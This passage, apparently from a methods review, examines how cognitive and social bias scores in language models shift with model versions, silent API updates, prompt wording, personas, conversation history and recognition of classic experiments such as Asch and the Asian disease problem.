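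Results on social bias are similarly mixed. *When LLMs Imagine People* (2026) asked five OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5, to invent people, and measured how strongly the results followed stereotypes about names, gender, ethnicity and sexual orientation. The scores neither rose nor fell steadily, and some biases that had weakened returned in GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.

Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji (2026) argue in *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* that bias "intensifies across model generations". Their commentary concerns "sociocognitive" biases, which include judgments about people. The claim is too strong for cognitive biases in general, because Bini and colleagues' results on preferences fit it but their results on beliefs contradict it.

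### Models from 2025 and 2026

Few published studies run classic bias experiments on models released in 2026, and those that do cover only a few biases. Studies that repeat the same set of tests on many successive model versions are also rare. The patterns above therefore describe models up to early 2025, and there is no good reason to assume they hold for later ones.

*The Long Road to the Same Answer* comes closest to repeating Malberg and colleagues' study, giving some of its items to seven models released in 2025 or later. Anchoring was still in the human direction, but four of the other five biases were reversed in every model. Malberg and colleagues had found positive average scores for 28 of their 30 biases. Newer models may have learned to overcorrect, but the choice of items could also explain much of the change, since the later study uses only a small selection. A model with a reversed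 effect is still not neutral, because if it cuts a project's funding over money already spent, it is letting that money affect its decision.

Evidence on anchoring in stronger models is mixed. According to *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, two 2025 studies, one of them on price negotiations, found less anchoring in reasoning models. A 2026 study by Lou and Sun found that anchoring persisted in stronger GPT models even when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning or told the model to ignore the anchor.

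Models do better on problems with a right answer. The same paper cites a 2026 comparison on the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of rating two things together as more probable than one of them alone. GPT-5 made this mistake in 18.8 percent of judgments and people in 58.5 percent. All four large models that Bini and colleagues tested answered a conjunction question correctly every time, but that was a single classic question, so GPT-5 isn't necessarily worse than GPT-4.

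Imperatrice and colleagues gave the 2026 decision model Jev nine puzzles whose intuitive answer is wrong, similar to the bat-and-ball problem that GPT-3 failed. Jev answered each puzzle correctly in all 500 responses. However, its probabilities in the framing problem shifted with the wording, so a model can solve such puzzles and still be susceptible to framing.

### When a model changes without a new name

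Researchers comparing versions need to know which version they are testing. Most reach commercial models through an *API*, a connection that lets their program send prompts to the company's computers. The program specifies a model by name, and some names always point to the latest version. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) notes that providers can also change a model's parameters, its safety rules or the systems that run it while the API address stays the same. These *silent updates* can make a published score out of date without anyone noticing.

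For example, suppose a researcher publishes a framing index of 40 points, and another runs the same prompts three months later and gets 25. The model may have changed, the first study may have been wrong, or the difference may be due to chance. With 100 calls per wording and choices near an even split, the standard error is about 7 points for each index and about 10 points (7 × √2) for the difference between them. Chance could therefore easily produce a drop of 15 points, and only a change of about 20 points or more would be convincing. If the papers don't give the exact model version and the dates, readers can't tell whether the two researchers tried to test the same version.

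A model's behavior can drift between versions released under the same name. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a comparison by Chen, Zaharia and Zou of the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which found large changes on several tasks. When they asked the same version the same questions twice, its answers differed in 2.8 percent of cases for one model and 7.0 percent for the other. A difference between versions has to exceed this background rate to count as drift. The paper also cites later work by Kirgis and colleagues, who held long conversations with ChatGPT-5 and repeated them two months later. The ratio between harmful and helpful behavior had flipped, although the model's name was still the same.

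Performance can change abruptly when a model name starts to point to a different version. *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) gave GPT models the same materials science prediction task for 18 months, and their accuracy jumped in a single day when such a switch happened in November 2024. The task didn't test for bias, but bias scores from before and after that day would also have come from two different models.

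A model may change even when its name includes a date, which is supposed to identify a fixed version. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) measured how strongly GPT-4o's judgments shaped the preferences of an agent it was evaluating. The effect was 1.18 in May 2026. In June, with the same procedure and the same dated name (gpt-4o-2024-08-06), it was exactly zero in all eight runs. The paper concludes that a silent update is the only plausible explanation. Such a complete disappearance could also come from a fault somewhere between the program and the model, and eight runs in each month don't settle which it was.

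A better-documented case comes from *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), which splits a model's bias toward answering yes or no into several components and measures each separately. Between June and August, one component halved in a Claude model of the 4.6 generation while another did not change. Anthropic states that it does not update the parameters or configuration behind an existing model name. But in June the model had used its optional reasoning step in 59 percent of runs, and when the researchers later tried to restore the June behavior, the closest setup they found used it in 100 percent. The system around a model can change how often it reasons even if its parameters stay fixed. This could considerably change the score for a bias such as framing, where reasoning seems to help.

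Even a temporary fault can distort a result. *Test Before You Deploy* mentions routing errors that affected up to 16 percent of requests to one service. If 16 percent of calls went to a model with no framing effect, a true index of 50 points would be measured as 42.

A useful report therefore gives the full version name, the dates of the calls, the company that ran the model and the reasoning settings. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* also recommends recording reference behavior, so that later researchers can check whether they have the same model. For instance, they could repeat a few fixed questions before running the whole battery. The paper advises against relying on one summary number, since one component can change while the total stays nearly the same.

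Researchers can avoid most of these problems by downloading an open model and running it themselves. Using an open model isn't enough if another company runs it. Huang and colleagues give the exact dated name for GPT-4o mini, but they used a hosting company's "Turbo" versions of Llama and Qwen, so anyone repeating their work would need to know whether the company still runs those models the same way.

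## How scores change with wording, personas and settings

The same model's bias score can change when researchers reword the question, add a persona, change the temperature or ask the question later in a conversation.

### Repeating a prompt and rewording it

Lin recommends two checks that psychologists also use on questionnaires. *Test-retest reliability* is the agreement between repeated runs of the same prompt under the same settings. People may answer differently the second time because they are tired or in another mood, while a model's answers differ because of random sampling, tiny rounding differences in its calculations, or an unannounced update. *Parallel-forms reliability* is the agreement between differently worded prompts that should measure the same thing.

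Many researchers set the temperature to 0 to get repeatable answers. Malberg and colleagues ran all 20 of their models this way, and Huang and colleagues say the setting makes their battery reproducible. Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, describes the agreement between runs at temperature 0 as nearly perfect. Answers can still differ, because rounding can change which of two almost equally probable words the model picks, and an update to the model can change its answer. Most people also don't use models at temperature 0, so results at this setting may be a poor guide to how a model normally behaves.

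Repeated runs can also agree because some software stores each reply and returns it when the same prompt comes up again, which makes the test-retest reliability look perfect. According to Lin's earlier paper, OpenAI and Anthropic don't reuse replies this way, but a research team's own software might. Adding a unique code to every prompt prevents the reuse.

Even perfect repetition reveals nothing about other wordings. In this invented example, a researcher asks the Asian disease question in two ways:

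| Question | Sure option, gain wording | Sure option, loss wording | Index at temperature 1 | Index at temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Which program do you choose?" | 52% | 47% | 5 | 100 |
| "Which program would you pick?" | 48% | 53% | −5 | −100 |

At temperature 0, the model always gives the more probable answer, so the first question produces an index of 100 on every run and the second produces −100. Test-retest reliability is perfect, but the two wordings lead to opposite conclusions. At temperature 1, the same model shows hardly any framing effect with either question.

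Real models can be just as sensitive. Lin's 2027 review describes a study by Oh and Demberg, who repeated an earlier test of moral dilemmas on GPT models. Changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the models' preferences. Rephrasing the instruction to answer in one word as a polite question also changed their judgments. Other researchers cited in the review found that small changes in format, such as extra spaces, could change a model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points.

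Researchers who test many models can measure either type of reliability by scoring each model twice, with the same prompt or with two different wordings, and correlating the two sets of scores. Established human questionnaires commonly reach 0.70 to 0.90. A score's correlation with anything else can't exceed the square root of its reliability. A bias score with a reliability of 0.40 would therefore predict an agent's behavior only moderately well, with a correlation of at most about 0.63, even if the underlying bias completely determined that behavior.

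### Sampling error and wording error

Pagliaro's study also divides the uncertainty in its bias scores into a statistical part, which comes from having a limited number of answers, and a systematic part, which comes from the choice of prompt wording. The systematic part was larger for most of the biases.

Physicists also distinguish statistical from systematic uncertainty. Collecting more answers reduces only the statistical part. Andrey Seryakov, a former particle physicist at CERN who now studies AI behavior, argues that AI papers often leave out systematic uncertainty and that there is no universal method for finding it.

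An invented example shows why many of Pagliaro's effects could be significant across individual trials but not across prompt variants. Suppose a researcher writes a sunk cost test in five wordings and collects 100 answers per condition for each wording. The five indices are 30, 25, 20, 5 and −5 points, and they average 15.

- A *trial-level* analysis uses all the individual answers, 500 per condition. If the model's choices are near an even split, the average has a standard error of about 3.2 points. An index of 15 is 4.7 standard errors from zero, which is overwhelming evidence of an effect.
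- A *variant-level* analysis uses one index per wording, so it has five observations. Their standard deviation is 14.6 points, which gives the average a standard error of 14.6/√5, or about 6.5. An index of 15 is now only 2.3 standard errors from zero. With five observations it would have to be about 2.8 to be significant at the 5 percent level.

The five indices have a standard deviation of 14.6 points, but sampling alone would produce only about 7.1. Because variances add, differences in wording contribute a standard deviation of √(14.6² − 7.1²), or about 13 points.

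Pagliaro analyzed the individual trials with a mixed-effects model, a more careful method than pooling the answers. Such a model can account for some wordings making an agent more willing to continue in both conditions. But unless it also lets the effect of the cue vary between wordings, it will still leave out most of the disagreement between 30 and −5.

Both analyses can be correct because they test different things. The trial-level analysis tests whether the cue changed the answers to these five wordings on average. The variant-level analysis tests whether it would probably do so with other wordings, which a researcher needs to know before claiming that a model has a bias. However, a test with five observations easily misses a real effect, so failure to find one at this level doesn't prove that the model is unbiased, but it is a reason to write more wordings. Some of Pagliaro's effects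 were small, such as the sunk cost effect, which was weak or negligible in all eight models.

### Adding detail to the prompt

Knipper and colleagues wrote prompts for each scenario at five levels of detail, from a bare question to a version with background, clarifications and extra facts. The fullest version imitates a system that looks up relevant information before it answers.

More detail reduced most of the eight biases. Availability bias, the tendency to judge a risk by how easily an example comes to mind, fell the most, by up to 14.9 percent. One test question for it is whether flying or driving is safer, posed right after a story about an emergency landing. True information about the topic could easily help with a question like that. Overattribution, however, increased by up to 8.8 percent. In its example, an interviewer meets a well-qualified candidate who seems irritable, and must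 either ask if something is wrong or reject the candidate. A longer description may give the model more behavior to blame on the candidate's character, though Knipper and colleagues' results don't establish the reason.

These figures are the largest changes, so the typical effect of adding detail was smaller. They also don't measure parallel-forms reliability, because a prompt with new facts is a different task, and a sensible agent may answer it differently.

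Some of the change could also come from the scoring. Knipper and colleagues let the models answer freely. A program searched each reply for text resembling one of the options and checked whether the nearby words were positive or negative. If a more detailed prompt leads to a longer reply that discusses both options, the program has more chances to pick the wrong one. Checking a sample of replies by hand at each level would show whether this happened.

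### The shopkeeper and the economist

Researchers give a model a persona to change its answers. In a pilot experiment for CoBRA, Liu and colleagues tested whether the answers change as expected. They created twelve agents by running each of four models (Mistral 7B, Gemma 2 9B, GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V3) with a description of John Lin as a pharmacy shopkeeper, with a description of him as an economics professor, and with no description.

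Each agent answered 15 scenarios adapted from the Asian disease problem ten times each, giving 150 answers at a temperature of 0.25. The answers ranged from a strong preference for the gain wording (+2) to a strong preference for the loss wording (−2).

Earlier research suggests that economists are less susceptible to framing, so Liu and colleagues expected the economist to score lower than the shopkeeper. Because few people are economists, they also expected the agent with no description to resemble the shopkeeper and differ clearly from the economist. Only GPT-4o mini's results matched both expectations. Mistral's three agents behaved much alike. DeepSeek's economist was more susceptible than its shopkeeper, and Gemma's economist resembled the agent with no description more than it resembled the shopkeeper.

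The expectation about the agent with no description is debatable, because a language model without a persona is not an average member of the public. DeepSeek's result is harder to dismiss, because the persona moved its score in the wrong direction.

Liu and colleagues used two kinds of statistical test. One was a chi-square test, which compared how often the four models gave each of the five answers. The models differed significantly under all three persona descriptions (p < 0.01). For example, Mistral strongly favored the gain wording, while Gemma was more neutral. But the models also differed without a description, so this test doesn't show that the personas caused the inconsistency. It would be better to measure how far each persona shifted a model's answers from those it gave without a persona.

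The other test was an equivalence test, which is used to show that a difference is smaller than a set amount, here 0.5 points on the scale. The starting assumption is that the difference is at least that large, whereas in an ordinary test it is that there is no difference. Two agents pass if the 90 percent confidence interval for their difference lies entirely between −0.5 and 0.5. Most of the models either passed this test across the three descriptions or showed contradictory patterns.

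Failing the equivalence test doesn't show that two agents differ. Suppose the economist scores 0.3 points lower than the shopkeeper, with a standard error of 0.2. The 90 percent interval for the difference runs from about −0.03 to 0.63, so the true difference could be zero or could be more than 0.5. For GPT-4o mini, a failure to show equivalence is not evidence that the economist persona worked, and showing that it did would take an ordinary test of the difference between the model's economist and shopkeeper.

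Two agents can also differ detectably and still count as equivalent. If the standard error in the example were 0.08, the interval would run from 0.17 to 0.43. The economist would be detectably less susceptible, but by less than the 0.5-point margin that Liu and colleagues chose. Whether 0.3 points is too small a difference depends on how much real economists differ from other people on these questions, which the pilot didn't measure.

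Both tests also depend on how many independent answers there are. An agent at a temperature of 0.25 will often give the same answer to the same scenario ten times. If the correlation between those answers (ρ) is 0.8, the 150 answers carry as much information as 150/(1 + 9 × 0.8), or about 18, independent ones. Treating all 150 as independent makes the models look more different than the evidence supports, and makes the confidence intervals too narrow, so agents pass the equivalence test too easily. The difference between Mistral and Gemma may well remain after a correction, but the equivalence results are less certain. Averaging the ten answers to each scenario and comparing the 15 averages would avoid the problem.

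Since a strong persona can hide the effect of the cue, it is worth running every test without one too.

### The same bias on another subject

A score can also depend on what the scenario is about. ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) describes a peer-reviewed paper by Seth Wynes, Aarya Shah and Victoria Milardović of the University of Waterloo, who tested for status quo bias in chatbots' advice related to climate change. In one version of a question, a political staffer asks whether wind turbines should pause during bird migration, which would lose 1 percent of the emissions savings, and the chatbot advises against it. In the other version, the pause is already a policy and the staffer asks about repealing it, and the same chatbot advises keeping it.

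Wynes and colleagues wrote 24 policy scenarios by combining four topics, three roles for the user and two phrasings. They varied the size of the trade-off from 1 to 100 percent and presented each plan as either new or existing, which made 4,800 prompts for each of six chatbots. The chatbots recommended going ahead with about 70 percent of existing plans and 34 percent of new ones. Differences between the chatbots accounted for only 6.2 percent of the variation, and two newer models from 2026 showed the same pattern.

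The paper also gives the result as an odds ratio of 7.5, which sounds much larger than a doubling. The overall percentages give an odds ratio of (70/30)/(34/66), or about 4.5. Comparing answers within each scenario usually produces a higher ratio than pooling them, which may explain the difference.

On other subjects, Wynes and colleagues found little or no bias. Chatbots suggested vegetarian or vegan recipes 40 percent of the time and heat pumps 21 percent of the time, with no strong sign of a preference for what the user already had. They were 4.1 times more likely to recommend an electric car to someone whose old car was electric, but the researchers call this result tentative. It may also not be a bias, since that driver probably has a charger at home.

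Chatbots appeared to favor the status quo in politics but not in cooking, but this difference may reflect the design of the questions as well as their subject. Only the policy questions came in pairs that differed only in framing, while the others imitated everyday requests.

Malberg and colleagues had found that their 20 models, on average, strongly preferred change when a manager had to make the decision, which is the opposite of a status quo bias. The two studies used different models, answer formats and subjects. Any of these could explain the reversal, so neither score can yet be treated as a measure of status quo bias in general. To test the effect of the subject alone, a researcher could adapt Malberg and colleagues' template to climate policy and run the original and adapted versions on the same models.

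### Earlier messages in the conversation

Nearly all bias tests begin with an empty conversation, but users often explain their views before asking for advice. In *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Weerasekara, Kamarthi and Isaacs (2026) tested how these explanations affect nine biases in eight models, using up to 300 of Malberg and colleagues' scenarios for each bias.

The researchers ran the control and treatment versions of each scenario in three ways. In the first, the model saw only the question. In the second, a user described the situation and added a neutral message, and the model replied before receiving the question. The third was the same, except that the user's added message expressed one of nine human biases. Including the neutral message helps separate the effect of having a conversation from the effect of what the user says in it.

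The table gives the average strength of bias, ignoring its direction, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Model | Question only | After a neutral message | After a biased message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.342 | 0.400 | 0.372 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.350 | 0.436 | 0.401 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.367 | 0.414 | 0.407 |
| GPT-4o | 0.378 | 0.397 | 0.378 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.393 | 0.293 | 0.330 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.424 | 0.485 | 0.446 |
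| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.433 | 0.458 | 0.467 |
| Phi-4 | 0.437 | 0.488 | 0.470 |

A biased message raised the score in six of the eight models, compared with asking the question alone. A neutral message also raised it, usually by more. In five models, the biased message produced significantly less bias than the neutral one. Without the neutral condition, Weerasekara and colleagues would have attributed the increase to the user's bias, when it came from having a conversation at all.

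The ranking of the models also changed. Claude 3.5 Haiku had the fifth-lowest score when given the question alone, but the lowest after either kind of message. A company that relied on a standard test battery to choose a model for a chat service could pick the wrong one.

There was no sign that the models adopted the particular bias a user expressed. In Llama 3.1 8B, a message expressing the tested bias had about the same effect as one expressing a different bias (−0.020 and −0.026 compared with a neutral message), and the other models also showed no effect specific to the matching bias. The effect depended more on which bias was being tested. Only the planning fallacy, the habit of underestimating how long a task will take, grew consistently in all eight models.

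These increases may not be entirely due to bias, because scores that ignore direction also rise when answers become more erratic. Malberg and colleagues' random baseline scored 0.54, higher than any figure in the table. The average signed scores would help to separate bias from inconsistency.

Users influence models much more clearly when they propose an answer. In *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, simulated patients suggested a wrong diagnosis to six older models. Accuracy fell by 39 percentage points for GPT-3.5 Turbo and by 7 to 9 points for GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The patient's suggestion accounted for 81 percent of GPT-3.5 Turbo's errors and 47 percent of Gemini 1.5 Pro's, compared with the third expected if the models had chosen among the wrong diagnoses at random. The users in Weerasekara and colleagues' study had much less influence,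 possibly because they showed a biased way of thinking without necessarily giving the model an answer to copy.

### A minimum stability check

There is no standard for how many runs and wordings are enough. Lin suggests running the whole test 5 to 100 times, depending on how much the answers vary. Another option is to keep running it until the 95 percent confidence interval extends no more than, say, 0.2 points either side of the average on a five-point scale.

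As with scenarios, though, extra runs don't make up for having few wordings. In the sunk cost example above, wording gave the index a standard deviation of about 13 points. The researcher could divide the same 500 answers per condition in several ways:

| Wordings | Runs per wording | 95 percent interval for the average index |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | ± 18 points |
| 10 | 50 | ± 12 points |
| 25 | 20 | ± 8 points |
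| 50 | 10 | ± 7 points |

Using 25 wordings instead of 5 cuts the uncertainty by more than half with the same number of calls. Going beyond 25 helps less, and it is hard to write 50 versions of a question that all mean the same thing.

The subject of the scenario also affects scores, so a reasonable minimum is eight scenarios on different subjects, with three wordings of each. Running each wording ten times in each of the two conditions takes 480 calls. The wordings should differ in ways that have changed scores before, such as the labels and order of the options, the punctuation, and whether the prompt gives an instruction or asks a question. Someone other than the author should check that all three wordings of each scenario contain the same facts.

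The researcher then repeats the 480 calls under at least two other settings. One should use a different temperature, and the other should change whatever is most likely to vary in practice, such as an earlier user message for a chat service or the length of reasoning for a reasoning model. (Liu and colleagues vary both temperature and reasoning, but on agents whose biases they have already adjusted.) Running the original setting again on a later day tests whether the score repeats over time. With two other settings and the later rerun, the total is 1,920 calls, which is affordable when each answer is a single letter.

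The researcher should report the average index for each setting and for both days, with a confidence interval calculated from the eight scenario averages rather than the individual answers. They should also list the index for each of the 24 wordings and state how many reversed the effect. Lin warns against refining a prompt until it works and then publishing only the best result, so the researcher should settle on the wordings before seeing any scores. In the sunk cost example, an average of 15 points would be misleading without the range from −5 to 30, because someone who used only the wording that scored −5 would see a small effect in the opposite direction.

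## Whether a score reflects a bias: recognised experiments, refusals and answering habits

Suppose an agent reads that five participants chose the wrong line, and then chooses it too. It may tend to follow majorities in general, which would also affect its ordinary work. But it may instead have recognized Asch's experiment and played the part of a participant, or recalled that about a third of the answers in it were wrong. It may have taken something in the prompt, such as a persona that values harmony, as an instruction to agree. Or it may agree with most statements, whoever makes them.

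All five explanations predict the same answer, so even a stable and carefully calculated score can't distinguish between them. Their predictions differ once the researcher changes the task. If the agent has a standing tendency, the bias should persist with new content and a prompt that doesn't mention psychology. If it is recalling a known result, the bias should disappear when the content is new. If it is acting a part, the bias should disappear when it doesn't know which experiment it is in. If it has a habit of agreeing, it should keep agreeing even when agreement is no longer the biased answer.

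A control condition is not enough to tell these explanations apart. Huang and colleagues write every question with and without the cue, which lets them attribute any difference to the cue but not explain why it worked. Lin gives the example of a prompt that says everyone agrees with a claim and asks what the model thinks. Such a prompt may make words of agreement more probable without anything like the need to belong that leads people to conform.

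### The design of PsyAgentBench

Bose designed PsyAgentBench to separate some of these explanations by varying three things in every experiment.

- In the *named* condition, the prompt says which experiment is being run, for example that the agent is taking part in a replication of the Asch conformity experiment. In the *blind* condition, the same task appears as a routine exercise.
- The *canonical* version uses the textbook content. The *counterfactual* version has the same structure but invented content, such as strings of symbols instead of lines, or made-up commodities instead of real quantities. Nobody can check that the training data contained nothing similar.
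- The agent has no persona, an agreeable one ("warm, cooperative, and values group harmony highly") or a skeptical one that is comfortable disagreeing with others.

This makes 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 combinations. Bose ran each one 20 times with 8 to 12 items, at a temperature of 0.7. The published data contain 41,904 trials from seven experiments, two of which did not work as intended. The table shows the results of the other five for gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, without a persona:

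| Measure | Canonical, blind | Canonical, named | Counterfactual, blind | Counterfactual, named | Human figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity | 0% | 83.3% | 0% | 39.2% | 37% |
| Anchoring index | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 1.01 | 0.49 |
| Framing index (points) | 2 | 62 | 2 | 79 | 50 |
| Sunk cost index (points) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 35 |
| Refusals in the minimal-group task | 14.4% | 23.8% | 19.4% | 10.0% | None given |

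Only the Asch task also ran on other models (Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B), so the results in the other rows may be specific to gpt-oss-120B. Bose also used only one fixed scenario for each canonical and counterfactual version, so a difference between the two versions could come from the particular scenario rather than from its novelty.

### Effects that depend on naming the experiment

In the blind condition, where the prompt did not name Asch's experiment, gpt-oss-120B never gave the group's answer in 120 trials. When the prompt named the experiment, it gave the group's answer in 83.3 percent of trials, more than twice the human rate. Some of these replies stated the correct answer and then that the model would go along with the group, so it had not misjudged the lines. Naming the experiment made almost no difference to the results for either Llama model.

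People seem to react much less than models do to information about what an experiment is testing. Psychologists have long worried about *demand characteristics*, the clues that let participants guess what an experimenter hopes to find. *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) cites a test by Mummolo and Peterson with more than 12,000 participants, in which telling people the hypothesis did not change the effects. A model's behavior in a named experiment is therefore a poor guide to its behavior elsewhere, even if the same information would not affect the results of a human study.

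The change doesn't prove that the model recognized the experiment, because it may have read the word "conformity" in the name "Asch conformity experiment" as an instruction. Bose suggests testing this with a wrong label, such as calling the conformity task a study of anchoring. If the model then stopped conforming and repeated numbers instead, it would be following the label. Bose has not yet run this test, or one in which clues might give the experiment away without a label.

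The counterfactual version, which uses symbols instead of lines, provides some evidence about whether models are recalling the experiment. With the agreeable persona and the experiment named, Llama 3.3 70B conformed in 46.2 percent of trials with lines but only 3.8 percent with symbols. An evaluator who used only the textbook version would have reported a successful replication of Asch. For gpt-oss-120B, the figures were 96.7 and 85.8 percent, which Bose takes as a sign of a more general mechanism. But the agreeable persona values group harmony, which is close to an instruction to conform. Without the persona, gpt-oss-120B conformed in 83.3 percent of trials with lines and 39.2 percent with symbols, so familiar content seems to matter for this model too. The versions also differed in difficulty, since the Llama models got up to 10 percent of the symbol items wrong when they answered alone.

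The framing effect also depended on the label. In the blind condition, gpt-oss-120B nearly always chose the sure option under both wordings. In the named condition with the disease story, it chose the sure option 99.4 percent of the time under gain wording and 37.5 percent under loss wording. The gap was even larger with the invented story, where a model reciting the 1981 percentages would be expected to show a smaller one. The model may instead have learned a general rule that people in framing experiments switch options when the wording changes, and applied it to whatever story it received.

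An agent that almost always picks the sure option leaves little room for a framing effect to show, so the blind test could have missed a weak one. The skeptical persona provides a partial check, because in the blind condition it lowered the share choosing the sure option to about half under both wordings, where a shift would be visible. The gap between wordings was only 4 points with the disease story, although with the invented story it was 14 points in the direction opposite to a framing effect.

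Framing effects in language models can also appear without a label. The six models Chandramouli and Gernand tested had gaps of 27 to 79 points when they received only the scenario, and most of the scenarios weren't about disease.

### Anchoring and sunk cost

Anchoring depended on the model's knowledge and hardly at all on the label. On general-knowledge questions, the median index was zero under every label and persona. On invented quantities, it was between 0.90 and 1.01, so the model more or less repeated the anchor.

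Repeating the anchor may be rational. If a prompt mentions the number 400 and then asks for the price of a commodity that doesn't exist, 400 is the only information available. Bose gives this explanation the same weight as bias. The model doesn't show the intermediate behavior seen in people, who shift their estimates partway toward an anchor even when they know something about the quantity. Testing for that requires questions on which the model has partial information, and Bose has not tried any. Presenting the anchor as a random number would be another useful check.

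The experiment produced no sunk cost effect. The index was zero in nine of the twelve combinations and within 1.9 points of zero in the other three. The prompts say that the project has poor prospects and that abandoning it is more cost-effective, so the earlier spending may have had little chance to change the decision. Still, the result agrees with Pagliaro's.

### Refusals as a selection effect

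In a *minimal-group* experiment, researchers divide people into groups on a trivial basis, such as a preference for paintings by Klee or Kandinsky, and ask them to distribute points. People tend to give more to their own group. Without a persona, gpt-oss-120B often refused to distribute the points.

The refusal rate varied widely between the conditions that Bose wanted to compare. In the named condition with the painters' groups, it was 23.8 percent without a persona, 2.5 percent with an agreeable persona and 1.9 percent with a skeptical one. These opposite personas had a similar effect, so giving the model any identity may be enough to reduce refusals. A persona with only a name would test this.

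Naming the experiment increased refusals for the painters' groups but reduced them for groups created by a coin flip. Bose suggests that the name made it clear that the coin-flip exercise was harmless. Each change is only a little more than two standard errors, even if all 160 answers per condition are independent, so the pattern should be replicated before anyone tries to explain it. The difference between having a persona and having none is much larger.

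Refusals make the favoritism scores hard to compare. The index is the points for the agent's own group minus the points for the other group, divided by the total. In the named condition with the painters' groups, it was between 0.21 and 0.25 for both the agent without a persona and the agreeable agent. The agent without a persona refused 23.8 percent of calls. Assuming its index was 0.22, it would have been 0.17 if the agent had split the points equally in those calls, and 0.41, above the human figure of 0.35, if it had given everything to its own group. The agreeable agent refused so rarely that counting its refusals either way would hardly change its index, so two agents with similar scores may differ a lot in favoritism.

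The same problem affects the Cognitive Bias Index (CBI). If an agent refuses a fifth of the calls and scores 2.5 on the rest, its score could have been anywhere from 2.0 to 2.8 if it had answered every call. When a program reads only the probabilities of the five permitted answers, refusals don't appear in the data, so the researcher should report how much probability fell outside those answers.

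### Two adaptations that failed

Bose also adapted a reciprocity experiment, in which another participant makes a burdensome request of the agent, with or without doing it a favor first. The agreeable agent granted the request every time and the skeptical one almost never, whether or not they had received the favor. The persona determined the answer, so the favor could not affect it. Without a persona, the favor had no consistent effect, making agreement 1.23 times as likely in one condition and 0.77 times as likely in another.

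The personas may work as instructions in the other experiments too. Describing an agent as "comfortable disagreeing with others" is close to an instruction not to conform, and the skeptical persona eliminated conformity in all three models. But it also reversed the framing effect in the named condition, to −32 points with the disease story and −46 with the invented one, although nothing in the persona mentions gambling. Perhaps the model recognized the experiment and gave the opposite of the expected result, though Bose did not test this. Bose plans to repeat the experiments with personas that describe behavior without using words that overlap with the outcomes.

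The other failure was the false consensus experiment, where copies of one model served as the population, which made the human effect appear reversed. Any score that depends on other participants' answers will have this problem unless the researcher takes those answers from an outside population.

### Recognizing an experiment that nobody names

A model may recognize the experiment even from a blind prompt, and asking it is not a reliable way to find out. *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (2026) gave four models the designs of 675 cancer trials without their titles or registration numbers. Every model answered that it recognized at least 89 percent of them. But Claude gave the correct eight-digit registration number for 69 percent, GPT-5.5 for 63 percent, DeepSeek for 46 percent and Gemini for 43 percent. A model can't guess such a number from a trial's design, so it must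 have memorized these trials. It may also have memorized other trials without their numbers.

A model may recognize a study without knowing its result. *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026) tests separately for knowledge of the result by giving a model the reference for a paper and the claim in question, but no data, and asking for the effect size. An answer within 0.05 standard deviations of the published figure counts as possible recall. A bias researcher could test for both by asking the model first which experiment a prompt comes from and then what the original participants did.

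Two projects have checked whether models imitate people better in studies they recognize. One is *CogGym* (2026), in which Wu, Wang and colleagues compared 50 models with people on 258 experiments, mostly about commonsense reasoning. They showed some of the models the materials of 175 experiments and asked for the title of the paper. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the exact title for 16.6 percent of the experiments, Gemini 3 Flash for 10.3 percent and Claude Opus 4.7 for 2.9 percent. How close a model came to the right title correlated only weakly with how well its answers matched people's (0.10 to 0.12), and none of the correlations was significant.

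With this many experiments, the true correlation could still be as high as about 0.25, but recognition doesn't explain most of the differences in fit. The finding may not extend to the experiments in bias batteries, which are much more famous. A model might also know what people usually do in an experiment without knowing the paper's title.

Liu and colleagues ran a similar check on two of the classic studies in HumanStudy-Bench and found that being able to identify a study was neither necessary nor sufficient for reproducing its results. One study is about a company chairman whose business plan has a side effect on the environment. People say he harmed the environment intentionally when the side effect is bad, but they don't say he helped it intentionally in a matching story where the side effect is good. DeepSeek V3.2 identified this study in every run and gpt-oss-120B in only 5 percent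 of runs, yet both reproduced the effect almost perfectly. The other study is the trust game, where one player sends money to another and hopes to get some back. DeepSeek identified it in 95 percent of runs and gpt-oss-120B in 65 percent, but both reproduced the human results badly.

This is hard to reconcile with Bose's results, since both projects tested gpt-oss-120B. The difference may be due to method, because Liu and colleagues observed which studies a model identified without being told, whereas Bose named the experiment in the prompt. Bose's method gives more direct evidence that recognising an experiment can change a model's answer, though recognition may still be irrelevant to many other effects. One persona in HumanStudy-Bench tells the agent that it is a human participant in a psychological study, without saying which one. On average, this made no significant difference, so the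 effect may depend on naming the specific experiment.

Liu and colleagues also rewrote the two studies, once in different words and once with generic descriptions in place of names. Agreement with the human conclusions fell by no more than 5.2 percentage points. This makes word-for-word recall an unlikely explanation, but the rewritten versions kept the structure, the numbers and the answer options. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026), which studies memorization in a general knowledge test, argues that paraphrasing controls only for memorized wording. Knowledge a model has absorbed from many different texts can be detected only with new test material. Bose's counterfactual versions come closer to being new.

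Some researchers think it is better to tell the model about the experiment. *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* (2023) recommends stating which detail varies at random and what values it can take, so that the model doesn't assume other things have changed as well. This is a reasonable way to get a clean comparison when the aim is to predict what people would do. But this information could lead an agent to act out the expected result, so it is a bad idea when the aim is to study how the agent itself behaves. According to Lin, a vague prompt lets the model answer a different question from the one intended, while a very specific one may measure only how well it follows instructions.

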